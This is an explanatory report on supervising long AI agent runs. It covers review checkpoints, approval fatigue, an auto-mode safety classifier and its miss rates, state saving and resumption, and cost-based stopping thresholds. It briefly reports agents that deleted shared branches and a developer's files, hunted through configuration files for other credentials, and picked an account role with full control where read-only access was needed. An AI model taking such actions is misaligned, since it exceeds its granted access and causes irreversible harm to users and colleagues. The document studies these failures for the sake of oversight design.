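An operator who worries about what an agent might do partway through a run can pause it at review checkpoints instead of ending it. These checkpoints can come at fixed intervals, such as every 50 turns or every half hour, or at events, such as an attempt to delete data. Fixed intervals need only a counter or timer, while event triggers need software that recognises a risky action before it happens.

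### A deletion at turn 7

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) in a shared repository and then fix a failing test. At turn 7, the agent deletes every branch whose name matches a pattern, including some that colleagues are still using. From turn 15 on, it tries to fix the test by editing the wrong file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident similar to the deletion, in which an agent given an equally vague request deleted branches on a shared server.

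The table shows what different checkpoints would do, assuming that reviewers notice every problem they are shown and that interval reviews happen between turns.

| Checkpoint | Deletion at turn 7 | Wrong fix from turn 15 |
|---|---|---|
| After every 50 turns | Found 43 turns later | Found after 36 turns of work |
| After every 10 turns | Found 3 turns later | Found after 6 turns of work |
| Before any deletion | Prevented | Missed |
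| When the agent is unsure | Missed if the agent is confident | Missed if the agent is confident |

A shorter interval reduces the delay but doesn't prevent the deletion. If a harmful action is equally likely at any turn, the average wait for the next review with an interval of k turns is

(k − 1) / 2

turns. That is 24.5 turns with an interval of 50 and 4.5 with an interval of 10, but the number of reviews in a 100-turn run rises from 2 to 10. Even a review after every turn would come once the branches had gone. Short time intervals have the same weakness. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that speed, so a review every two minutes could have come after the damage was complete.

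The event trigger pauses the run before the deletion, but it misses the wrong fix because editing project files is ordinary work for a coding agent. Several software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace they had been given. A periodic review can catch such problems. In one of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, the decisive mistake was searching the wrong part of the code, which no practical trigger would flag.

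An event trigger can also fail to detect the event. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the script do anything. If the agent had put its deletion inside a script, a rule that looked for delete commands would have missed it.

### Choosing the events

Irreversible actions are the best points to pause for review, because a later review can't undo them. They also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that paused before each irreversible call would pause about 8 times in 1,000 calls. With one call per turn, a review every 50 turns would pause it 20 times and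 still come too late to prevent the harm. But the rate varies widely between agents. One whose job is to email customers would pause constantly, so its operator would need a narrower trigger.

Spending can trigger a pause either as an event or at an interval. A purchase is an event, and an operator can require approval for purchases above a certain price. The cost of running the agent builds up gradually, so a cap like the one Avilla demonstrated works as an interval measured in dollars.

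A request for new access can reveal a problem before damage occurs. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that failed to log in to a service began searching configuration files for other credentials. In a third, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full control of the account.

Pausing when the agent is uncertain can catch problems that no rule anticipates, such as an ambiguous request. It doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong, which is common. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the models still predicted success well past the halfway point of most runs that ended in failure.

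### Supervision in real use

In its usage study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic calls each such stretch a turn, though a turn can include many calls to the model.

The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. A review after 45 minutes would have affected only about one stretch in a thousand. Agents probably work alone for longer now than these figures suggest. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, where software approves most actions, than under the previous default.

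As people gained experience with Claude Code, they let it run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of stretches of work that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users approve fewer individual actions but watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

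That explanation is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more problems. Users who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it can detect, to some extent, when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

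Most of these stops had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 stretches, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to ask for credentials or access (12%) and for approval before an action (11%). When users interrupted, 32% did so to correct the agent or add technical context, and 17% did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a timer might have helped with.

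These logs come from one company, and its coding product is used overwhelmingly for software work. For agents that customers build themselves, Anthropic sees separate tool calls and can't reliably join them into runs. It also can't see whether a person later reviews the result, and it can't always tell real work from tests. Claude classified the actions, including the 0.8% that appeared irreversible.

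The more serious gap for choosing a checkpoint is that the logs record when people intervened, but not what would have happened if the software had paused the run earlier, later or not at all.

### Approval fatigue

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rates don't prove that people are careless. How often people refuse a dangerous request is a more useful measure.

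Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

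The classifier in auto mode, a model that checks actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more.

Anthropic used these results to promote auto mode, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have causes other than fatigue. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous request at random. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low overall rate, since more than four fifths of testers approved the command even early in a session.

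Other evidence suggests that people become less careful. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than the growing trust that Anthropic suggested in its usage study.

Frequent approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and the requests were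 uninformative in 31, with some overlap. The study covers only reports of harm, so it can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

Medicine has a longer record of this problem. Hospital and clinic software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of recommended care, but clinicians dismiss many of these alerts. A recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, calls alert fatigue the central challenge for such systems.

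Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received more than 1.2 million reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled was not clearly related to acceptance, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

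These are correlations across clinicians, and accepting a reminder is not always the right decision. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share dismissed. Ancker and colleagues' own results still suggest that operators should first remove repeated and uninformative requests.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), an "always allow" button reduces approval fatigue but silently widens what the agent can do without asking. A run can instead pause for a person to approve its plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people do engage with some requests, though it isn't a precise measure of care because a rejected plan may only need a small change. A plan review before the first edit could also have caught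 the wrong fix in the branch example, if the plan named the file.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second, a dangerous action can pass unnoticed among hundreds of routine ones. This is a model, not a study of real reviewers, but it shows a problem with judging a trigger only by how many dangerous actions it flags, since each unnecessary request can make the next review less reliable.

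### Control returned after repeated blocks

Auto mode reduces the number of requests by having the classifier review risky actions first. The classifier skips edits inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. For most other actions, a fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check rechecks whatever the first one flags.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or ends the run if there is no user interface. Anthropic calls the rule a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, but gives no data to support either number.

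Anthropic reports that the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If these errors were independent, three particular harmless actions in a row would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of all being blocked, and an agent would accumulate 20 wrong blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent often retries something similar. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the agent is persisting after being blocked or that the classifier keeps misinterpreting the task, and a person could help in either case.

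This supports a small number, but not three in particular. With two blocks the chance would be about 1 in 60,000, which might also be acceptable. To justify its choice, Anthropic would need to report how often sessions reach each number of blocks and what people find when they review those sessions.

The rule doesn't stop a dangerous action that the classifier allows. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. The first check alone missed 6.6%, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 20 times as many as the full system. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

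Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

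### Official requirements

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to override the system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

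Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how many actions a system can take, or how long it can run, between reviews. The only number it sets is the two people who must verify certain biometric identifications. Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in employment, education and law enforcement. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU has postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

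The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users can add their own conditions, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. The framework's advice on human oversight doesn't specify an interval between reviews.

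IMDA also recommends checking whether reviewers are still paying attention. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may mean they are approving automatically. By that measure, the 3% rejection rate in Claude Code would be worth investigating.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, recommends human approval before actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. The agencies want agents to stop and ask when a situation is uncertain, but say designers or operators should decide when approval is required. They also recommend controls that can interrupt long-running tasks, but don't specify a time limit.

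The Singapore framework includes a review at a fixed interval in its case study of Dayos, a company whose agents handle support tickets. For changes that are easy to reverse, the agent acts alone, and a reviewer audits a sample of its decisions biweekly. The review can wait because mistakes in these changes cause no lasting damage. For riskier changes, which make up 30% of tickets, an engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out. The agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

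## How often should a long run save its state?

A crash can wipe out hours of an agent's work. State checkpoints limit that loss by letting the run resume from its latest save. The best interval between saves depends on how long a save takes and how often runs crash. Operators can measure both, so this interval has a firmer basis than most limits on run length.

### What a save holds

According to UK AISI, an Inspect save contains the agent's own state (such as its messages), the files in chosen sandbox folders, and the run's event history. By default, the only chosen folder is the user's home directory. Inspect does not save running programs or anything outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent edits code in its home directory, starts a database server and emails a colleague, and the run then crashes. After the restart, the agent has its code and its messages about the server, but the server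 is no longer running and the colleague still has the email.

At the end of each turn, Inspect checks whether a save is due. If it is, Inspect writes the messages and history, copies the files that have changed, and then writes a small record file. A save is usable only once that record exists, so if the run crashes during a save, the previous save is still the latest usable one. When the operator retries the run, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs its setup script, restores the saved files, reloads the messages and history, and lets the agent continue. A run that crashed before its first save starts from the beginning.

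Inspect never interrupts a turn to save. If a command takes an hour, Inspect doesn't save until it finishes, so a crash in the 59th minute loses all of that work.

Other software saves less. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 agent systems and found that some, including LangGraph, save the conversation and the progress through the workflow but not the agent's files or running programs. After a restart, LangGraph repeats any model and tool calls made after the save.

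### Two defaults

Inspect saves every 500,000 tokens by default. Hawk, METR's software for running Inspect evaluations, saves every 10 minutes, according to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*. Both intervals apply only once an operator has turned saving on.

UK AISI gives no reason for its number. METR describes a time trigger as simple but doesn't explain why the interval is 10 minutes. It advises operators to choose the longest interval of work they could accept losing, because each save uses storage and adds a delay.

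A token interval covers fewer turns as a run goes on, because Inspect's total includes the history the model rereads. In the invented run where each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first three saves would come after turns 22, 31 and 38. By turn 80, Inspect would be saving about every three turns.

The two defaults also save different things. Hawk keeps no sandbox files unless the task specifies which folders to copy. Many agents don't support saving yet, and by default a failed save produces only a warning and the run continues. METR therefore recommends using a short run to check that saves are happening before relying on them in a run that takes days.

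### The Young-Daly rule

Operators of large computers faced the same question long before AI agents existed. Young (1974), in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, proposed a formula that Daly (2006) later refined. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues derive the formula from two kinds of waste in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*.

Let C be the time a save takes, W the working time between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving costs C for every W of work, which is a share of C/W. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the computer has to redo W/2 of work about once every M, which is a share of W/(2M). Together,

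wasted share ≈ C/W + W/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −C/W² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives

W = √(2 × C × M)

At this interval, the two kinds of waste are equal. Restarting after each failure also takes time, but that time doesn't depend on the interval, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

Suppose a save takes 20 seconds and a run fails on average every 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. The best interval is √(2 × 20 × 36,000) = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. The table shows the waste at this and other intervals.

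| Interval | Time spent saving | Work redone | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.7% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 10 minutes | 3.3% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 20 minutes | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 40 minutes | 0.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 80 minutes | 0.4% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

Saving at half or twice the best interval adds less than one percentage point of waste, so rough estimates of C and M are good enough.

Inspect saves every 500,000 tokens by default, which would be every 20 minutes for an agent that uses 25,000 tokens a minute. This matches the best interval in the example, but only with the invented figures. At 100,000 tokens a minute, the same default would save every 5 minutes. Hawk's default of 10 minutes would be the best interval if saves took 5 seconds, or if they took 20 seconds and failures came every two and a half hours. The documentation for the two defaults gives neither save times nor failure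 rates, so we can't tell how close either is to the best interval.

The interval changes slowly because of the square root. It doubles to 40 minutes if failures become four times rarer, and halves to 10 if saves become four times faster. A run much shorter than the interval hardly needs saving. With a failure every 10 hours, about one 10-minute run in 60 would crash, and restarting it would waste about 5 minutes.

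The formula minimises lost time. Redoing work uses model tokens and saving doesn't, so an operator who cares mainly about the bill should save at shorter intervals than the formula gives.

### Where the rule needs adjusting

The rule assumes that work stops during a save. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) counts only the part of a save that delays the work. For agents that part can be very small, because the sandbox is often idle while the model writes its reply. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves during this wait. If saving caused no delay, the formula would give an interval of zero, which for an agent means saving after every turn. Storage and disk traffic would then be the only reasons to save less often.

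The rule also assumes that a run can save at any moment, but waiting for the end of a turn usually reduces efficiency only slightly. In an example from Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, the best interval is about two hours, and a program that can save only every 20 minutes is still at least 99% as efficient as one that can save at exactly the right time. The wait matters more when single turns last about as long as the best interval.

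Failures may not be equally likely throughout a run. If they are more common early on, the intervals between saves should grow as the run continues. An agent whose programs slowly fill the machine's memory would be more likely to fail later, so it would need more frequent saves then.

An operator who doesn't know the failure rate can start by guessing the time between failures. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest lowering that estimate, for instance by half, if a failure comes before the first save, and raising it after several intervals without one. They also describe adjusting the interval between saves until the total time spent saving equals the expected time spent redoing work. The Inspect framework records how long each save took, which gives the operator the first of those two figures.

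Evaluators who run many tasks at once may need to save more often than the rule suggests, because the evaluation isn't finished until the last run is. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a case with 300 parallel tasks of 10 hours each, where a save takes 6 minutes and each task has a 0.5% chance of failing. The rule gives an interval of about 20 hours, so no task would save before it finished. A single task would then take 10.4 hours on average, but the whole set would take more than 14. Four extra saves per task would reduce that to under 12.75 hours.

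Finally, the rule assumes that the software detects a failure immediately. Saxena and colleagues consider a system that fails every hour and takes one second to save. The best interval between saves is 1.4 minutes if errors are detected immediately, but slightly more than two minutes if they go undetected for two minutes. They also recommend keeping more than one save, because the latest may already contain the error.

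An agent's own mistakes often go unnoticed for much longer than that, as in the failed runs that Shen and colleagues restarted. Because Inspect resumes from the latest save, it would restore the mistake too. Frequent saves protect against crashes, but undoing a wrong decision requires an older save and a way to tell which saves came before the mistake.

### Saving when something has changed

Many turns leave the sandbox unchanged, for instance when an agent only reads a file. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks after each turn which files and running programs have changed, and saves only what the agent would need after a crash.

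The researchers tested Claude Code and iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench and SWE-agent on SWE-bench, each on 100 tasks it had already solved. They replayed the recorded runs with one crash at a random point and counted how many still ended correctly.

| | Claude Code | iFlow-cli | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after restoring the chat only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Correct after restoring chat and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
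| Correct with Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turns after which Crab saved nothing from the sandbox | 87% | 70% | 75% |

The contents of a save can therefore matter far more than its frequency. Restoring files alone was enough on SWE-bench, where agents rarely leave programs running, but usually not on Terminal-Bench. Inspect's saves resemble the second row, and Hawk's resemble the first if the task doesn't specify any folders. This could bias evaluation results, because a run that resumes in a damaged sandbox may fail and count against the agent.

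The replays were harsher than real use in one respect, because a recorded agent can't repair what the crash broke. In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, Wu and colleagues also let a live model continue after the crash. With only the chat restored, the live model succeeded on 28% of tasks, compared with 6% in replay. With both chat and files restored, it succeeded on 34%, compared with 48% in replay, perhaps because some of its attempted repairs made things worse.

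*TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when saving files is enough to rebuild the sandbox. Each action has to run as a new process and finish completely. No later action can depend on a background program, an open connection or an interactive session, and every file the agent will need again has to be in a folder that the software saves. If a run breaks these conditions, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running instead of rebuilding it. In Inspect, a task can register code that runs when the task resumes, and that code could restart a server the agent depends on.

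Saving everything after every turn also gave 100% correct results, but it could be very slow. With 16 sandboxes on one machine, it didn't slow Claude Code at all. With 96, tasks took 3.78 times as long as they did without crashes or saves, because the sandboxes competed for the same disks. Restarting from scratch after the crash made tasks take up to 1.67 times as long, while Crab added at most 1.9% to the running time.

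Restarting looks worse here than it would in practice, because every task crashed. The tasks typically took two to three minutes, so at a rate of one failure every 10 hours, fewer than one in 100 would have crashed, and restarting those few would have been sensible. The slowdown from saving everything would remain, because it doesn't depend on crashes.

These results favour saving when something changes over saving after a fixed number of turns, at least for the sandbox. A counter can trigger a save after ten turns of reading and miss an important change made just before a crash. The conversation changes every turn and takes little space to store, so Crab records all of it. Most of Crab's file saves took less than a tenth of a second. Saving running programs can take much longer. When 64 sandboxes each saved a gigabyte of program memory at once, the saves took 47 seconds. With a failure every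 10 hours, the Young-Daly rule would give an interval of about a minute and a half between saves that take a tenth of a second, and about half an hour between saves that take 47 seconds.

Detecting the changes is the difficult part. About 60% of iFlow-cli's tool calls on Terminal-Bench were shell commands, whose text often doesn't show what they will alter. Crab monitors the operating system instead. On 2,063 hand-labelled turns, it missed no changes and wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the turns without one. Operators without such a tool can get part of the benefit from Inspect, which by default stores only data that has changed since the previous save, although it still has to look for changes each time.

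### The budget after a restart

A resumed run has to count the budget it has already used toward its limit. Suppose a run has a limit of 2 million tokens, saves at 1.5 million and crashes at 1.9 million. If the count reset to zero, the agent could keep its first 1.5 million tokens of work and add another 2 million. Its score would reflect a limit of 3.5 million, while runs that didn't crash had only 2 million. A run that crashed often enough might never reach its limit.

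UK AISI added state checkpoints to Inspect on 22 June 2026, but until a fix on 30 August, resumed runs started again with their full token, dollar, turn and time budgets. Saves from versions before the fix still resume with usage at zero. Inspect also doesn't restore usage counts for limits that cover only part of a run. Evaluators comparing results from that summer should check whether any runs had been resumed.

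Even when Inspect restores the budget, it uses the figure recorded at the save. In the example, the agent would resume with 1.5 million tokens used and stop at 2 million, but the operator would pay for 2.4 million, including the 400,000 lost in the crash. Leaving out the lost tokens is fair when measuring ability, because the agent kept nothing from that work, but an operator who needs a firm cap on spending has to count them separately.

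Starting several runs from one save creates a similar problem, since each copy could receive the whole remaining budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves each copy's budget from its parent's budget, so copying a run doesn't increase the total.

### Actions that happen twice

Restoring a save can't undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox. Suppose the software saves after turn 40, the agent pays an invoice in turn 41, and the run crashes in turn 42. The restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

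Many services protect against this by rejecting a request they have already received. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that this protection fails with agents because a restored model doesn't produce exactly the same tool call. A second payment request with a different reference number looks like a new payment. The paper proposes but does not implement a system in which another model compares the meaning of each irreversible call with earlier ones. That model could also make mistakes.

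Repeated actions can also corrupt files inside the sandbox if the agent and its files are restored to different points. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that writes "a" to a file and then adds "b". If recovery after a crash restores the file with both letters but returns the agent to a point before it added "b", the agent adds "b" again and the file contains "abb". Crab avoids this by giving the agent its recorded replies, without repeating the actions, until the agent has caught up with the file.

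Operators can reduce the risk by saving straight after each irreversible action, which Inspect lets an agent's code do. If such actions are as rare as Anthropic estimated, this adds few saves. A crash between the payment and the save would still leave the payment out of the saved state. To cover this, the software can first record the intended payment in a log that restoring a save doesn't erase. After a restart, it can check with the bank whether the payment went through before the agent tries again.

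## What evidence would justify a particular threshold?

Whether to stop a run depends on what the rest of it is likely to achieve and cost. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

chance of success from here × value of success > expected remaining cost

Suppose a finished task is worth $50 and a run has a 10% chance of success from its current point. Continuing is then worth $5 on average. The operator should let the run go on if finishing it will cost another $3, but stop it if finishing will cost $6. The money already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't recover it.

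The same run would be worth another $6 if the result were worth $100, or if a better model raised the chance of success to 20%. A price cut that lowered the remaining cost to $3 would also change the decision. A threshold may therefore be wrong for a different task, model or price.

The value of success also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a fresh attempt would cost $4 and succeed 40% of the time, so it is worth 40% × $50 − $4 = $16. The operator can still make that attempt if the current run fails, so success now would add only $50 − $16 = $34. A 10% chance of success then justifies spending up to $3.40, rather than $5.

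### From the rule to a turn limit

An operator can estimate a particular run's chance of success from past runs. In this invented example, an operator let 1,000 runs on similar tasks continue for up to 300 turns.

| Turns so far | Runs still going | Succeed later | Average remaining cost | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 160 (40%) | $2 | $5 |
| 100 | 150 | 30 (20%) | $3 | $15 |
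| 150 | 60 | 3 (5%) | $3 | $60 |

The break-even value is the remaining cost divided by the chance of success. If a result is worth $50, runs should continue past turn 100 but stop at turn 150. If it is worth $10, they should stop by turn 100. If the model's price halves, the break-even value at turn 150 falls to $30, so a $50 result justifies continuing.

This comparison assumes that a run either stops now or continues to its end. A short extension can be worthwhile even when running to the end isn't, for instance if most late successes come within the next ten turns. The operator should calculate the total value of successes minus the total cost at each limit, and choose the limit where the result is highest.

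The last row is too uncertain to show whether a $50 result justifies going further. With 3 successes in 60 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success is about 1% to 14%, so the break-even value could be anywhere from $22 to nearly $290. The operator would need many more runs that reach turn 150 to narrow that range enough to decide.

Calibration runs must go well past the proposed limit, because data collected under a limit can support only a lower one. If the operator had capped the runs in the table at 100 turns, the last row would not exist, and the second row would show 150 censored runs with no sign that 30 of them would have succeeded with more turns.

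Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, tested a related rule on agents that make several attempts at a task and keep the best result. A small predictor estimates how much continuing the current attempt would improve that result, and the software ends the attempt if the estimate is at or below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers tested 42 values by replaying complete runs from 200 validation tasks. They rejected any value that lowered the quality of results by more than a set allowance, such as 5%, and chose the cheapest of the rest. If no value qualified, agents ran in full.

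On separate test tasks in three text environments, the method generally used fewer tokens than an adapted version of FailFast for the same quality. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each combination of model and environment. Their threshold applies only to the predicted improvement, so two attempts with the same prediction get the same decision even if one has ten times as much work left. An operator who knows the price of the remaining work should include it in the decision.

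### StopLoss

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, describe in unusual detail how they set a threshold and what its drawbacks were. StopLoss is a monitor for coding agents, made of five copies of the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained each copy on short excerpts from recorded runs of 4,867 tasks. They labelled each excerpt by how its run ended, so every excerpt from a failed run became an example of when to stop.

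StopLoss checks a run after the agent's 5th tool step and every third step after that. At each check, it calculates a failure score between 0 and 1 from the step count and the agent's last three actions with their results. If the average score of the five copies reaches the threshold, the run ends.

To set the threshold for GPT agents, Liang and colleagues used 90 successful runs on tasks from code repositories that were not in the training data. They recorded each run's highest score at any check, because a single high score is enough to stop a run. They wanted to stop at most 5% of successful runs, or 4 of the 90, so they set the threshold at 0.876, just above the fifth-highest of these scores.

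They then replayed finished runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 from SWE-bench Pro. The Claude runs had a separate threshold, based on 76 successful Claude runs.

| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
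| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

A rule based only on the number of steps was no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for StopLoss. This is limited evidence against turn limits, because the study compared runs at points where they had cost similar amounts, which removes much of the information in run length. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in all four settings. Most runs were also short, with a median of 13 to 16 tool steps for GPT-5.6 Luna's successes, and every run was capped at 100 turns, so the study can't show whether 100 turns is a good limit. The AUROCs also combine different tasks, so StopLoss may be detecting hard tasks as much as failing runs.

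### When stopping pays

Liang and colleagues derive a simple test of whether a monitor saves money. Let g be the share of execution cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original execution cost, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Stopping changes total cost by a factor of 1 − g + m and the number of solved tasks by a factor of 1 − r, so

new cost per solved task ÷ old cost per solved task = (1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

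This ratio is below 1 only if g > m + r, meaning that the share of cost avoided exceeds the monitoring cost plus the share of successes lost.

The researchers also tried large general-purpose models as monitors. On Claude Sonnet 4.6's Verified runs, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.747. Using it avoided 16.0% of execution cost and lost 4.3% of successes, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs themselves. The cost per solved task therefore rose by 34.7%, since (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) ÷ (1 − 0.043) = 1.347. With the same predictions, the checks would have lowered the cost per solved task only if they had cost less than 11.7% of execution, about a quarter of their actual price.

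A fixed turn limit adds no monitoring cost, so it is worth using if it reduces total cost by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of successes. This makes it harder to improve on than one would expect from how poorly it predicts which runs will fail.

The break-even rule implicitly values a lost success at the average cost of a solved task, which makes sense only if the operator can replace lost successes at that cost. If a success is worth ten times its average cost, the test becomes g > m + 10r.

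GPT-5.6 Luna's 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified cost $28.44, or about 9 cents per solved task. The reported figures imply that StopLoss saved about $1.54 after its own cost and lost 3 of 306 successes. That is a saving of about 50 cents per lost success. If a bug fix is worth $50, the operator would be almost $150 worse off, though rerunning the nine stopped tasks would probably recover some of that. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss lost 40 of Luna's 144 successes, and the saving works out to only 25 to 30 cents per lost success.

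The 4.5% saving on Verified is also fragile, because three of the eight failing runs that StopLoss correctly stopped in the full set accounted for 66% of the cost avoided. Liang and colleagues also charged the full price for cached input, which makes the runs look more expensive relative to the monitor. The saving would disappear if the cost of monitoring relative to the runs were 3.8 times as high. Kumar found that ignoring caching made even runs under 40 turns look 5.3 times too expensive, but Liang and colleagues' runs were shorter, so their factor may be lower.

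### The same threshold on other tasks and models

With the same threshold and agent, StopLoss stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. It ranked runs about equally well on both (AUROCs of 0.622 and 0.614), so a similar AUROC doesn't mean that a threshold will transfer.

Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs on Pro gave StopLoss more chances to raise a false alarm. This can't explain much of the difference, because a successful run of median length was checked three times on Verified and four times on Pro. Their other explanation, that successful runs on Pro received higher failure scores, probably matters more.

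Calibrating on a mixture of tasks isn't enough either, as the threshold for Claude shows. About a third of its calibration runs came from Pro, yet it stopped 9 of the 107 successful runs on Pro and none of the 326 on Verified. An operator with several kinds of task should measure the false-stop rate for each.

A threshold may also fail with a new model. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) used SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models to audit the type of predictor used in EarlyEval. For each model, Cao trained the predictor on the other models' runs and checked whether its confidence was accurate on the model left out. Cao found no sign of a general failure across models, but did find two persistent errors. The predictor was overconfident by about 14 percentage points when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and by about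 11 points when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

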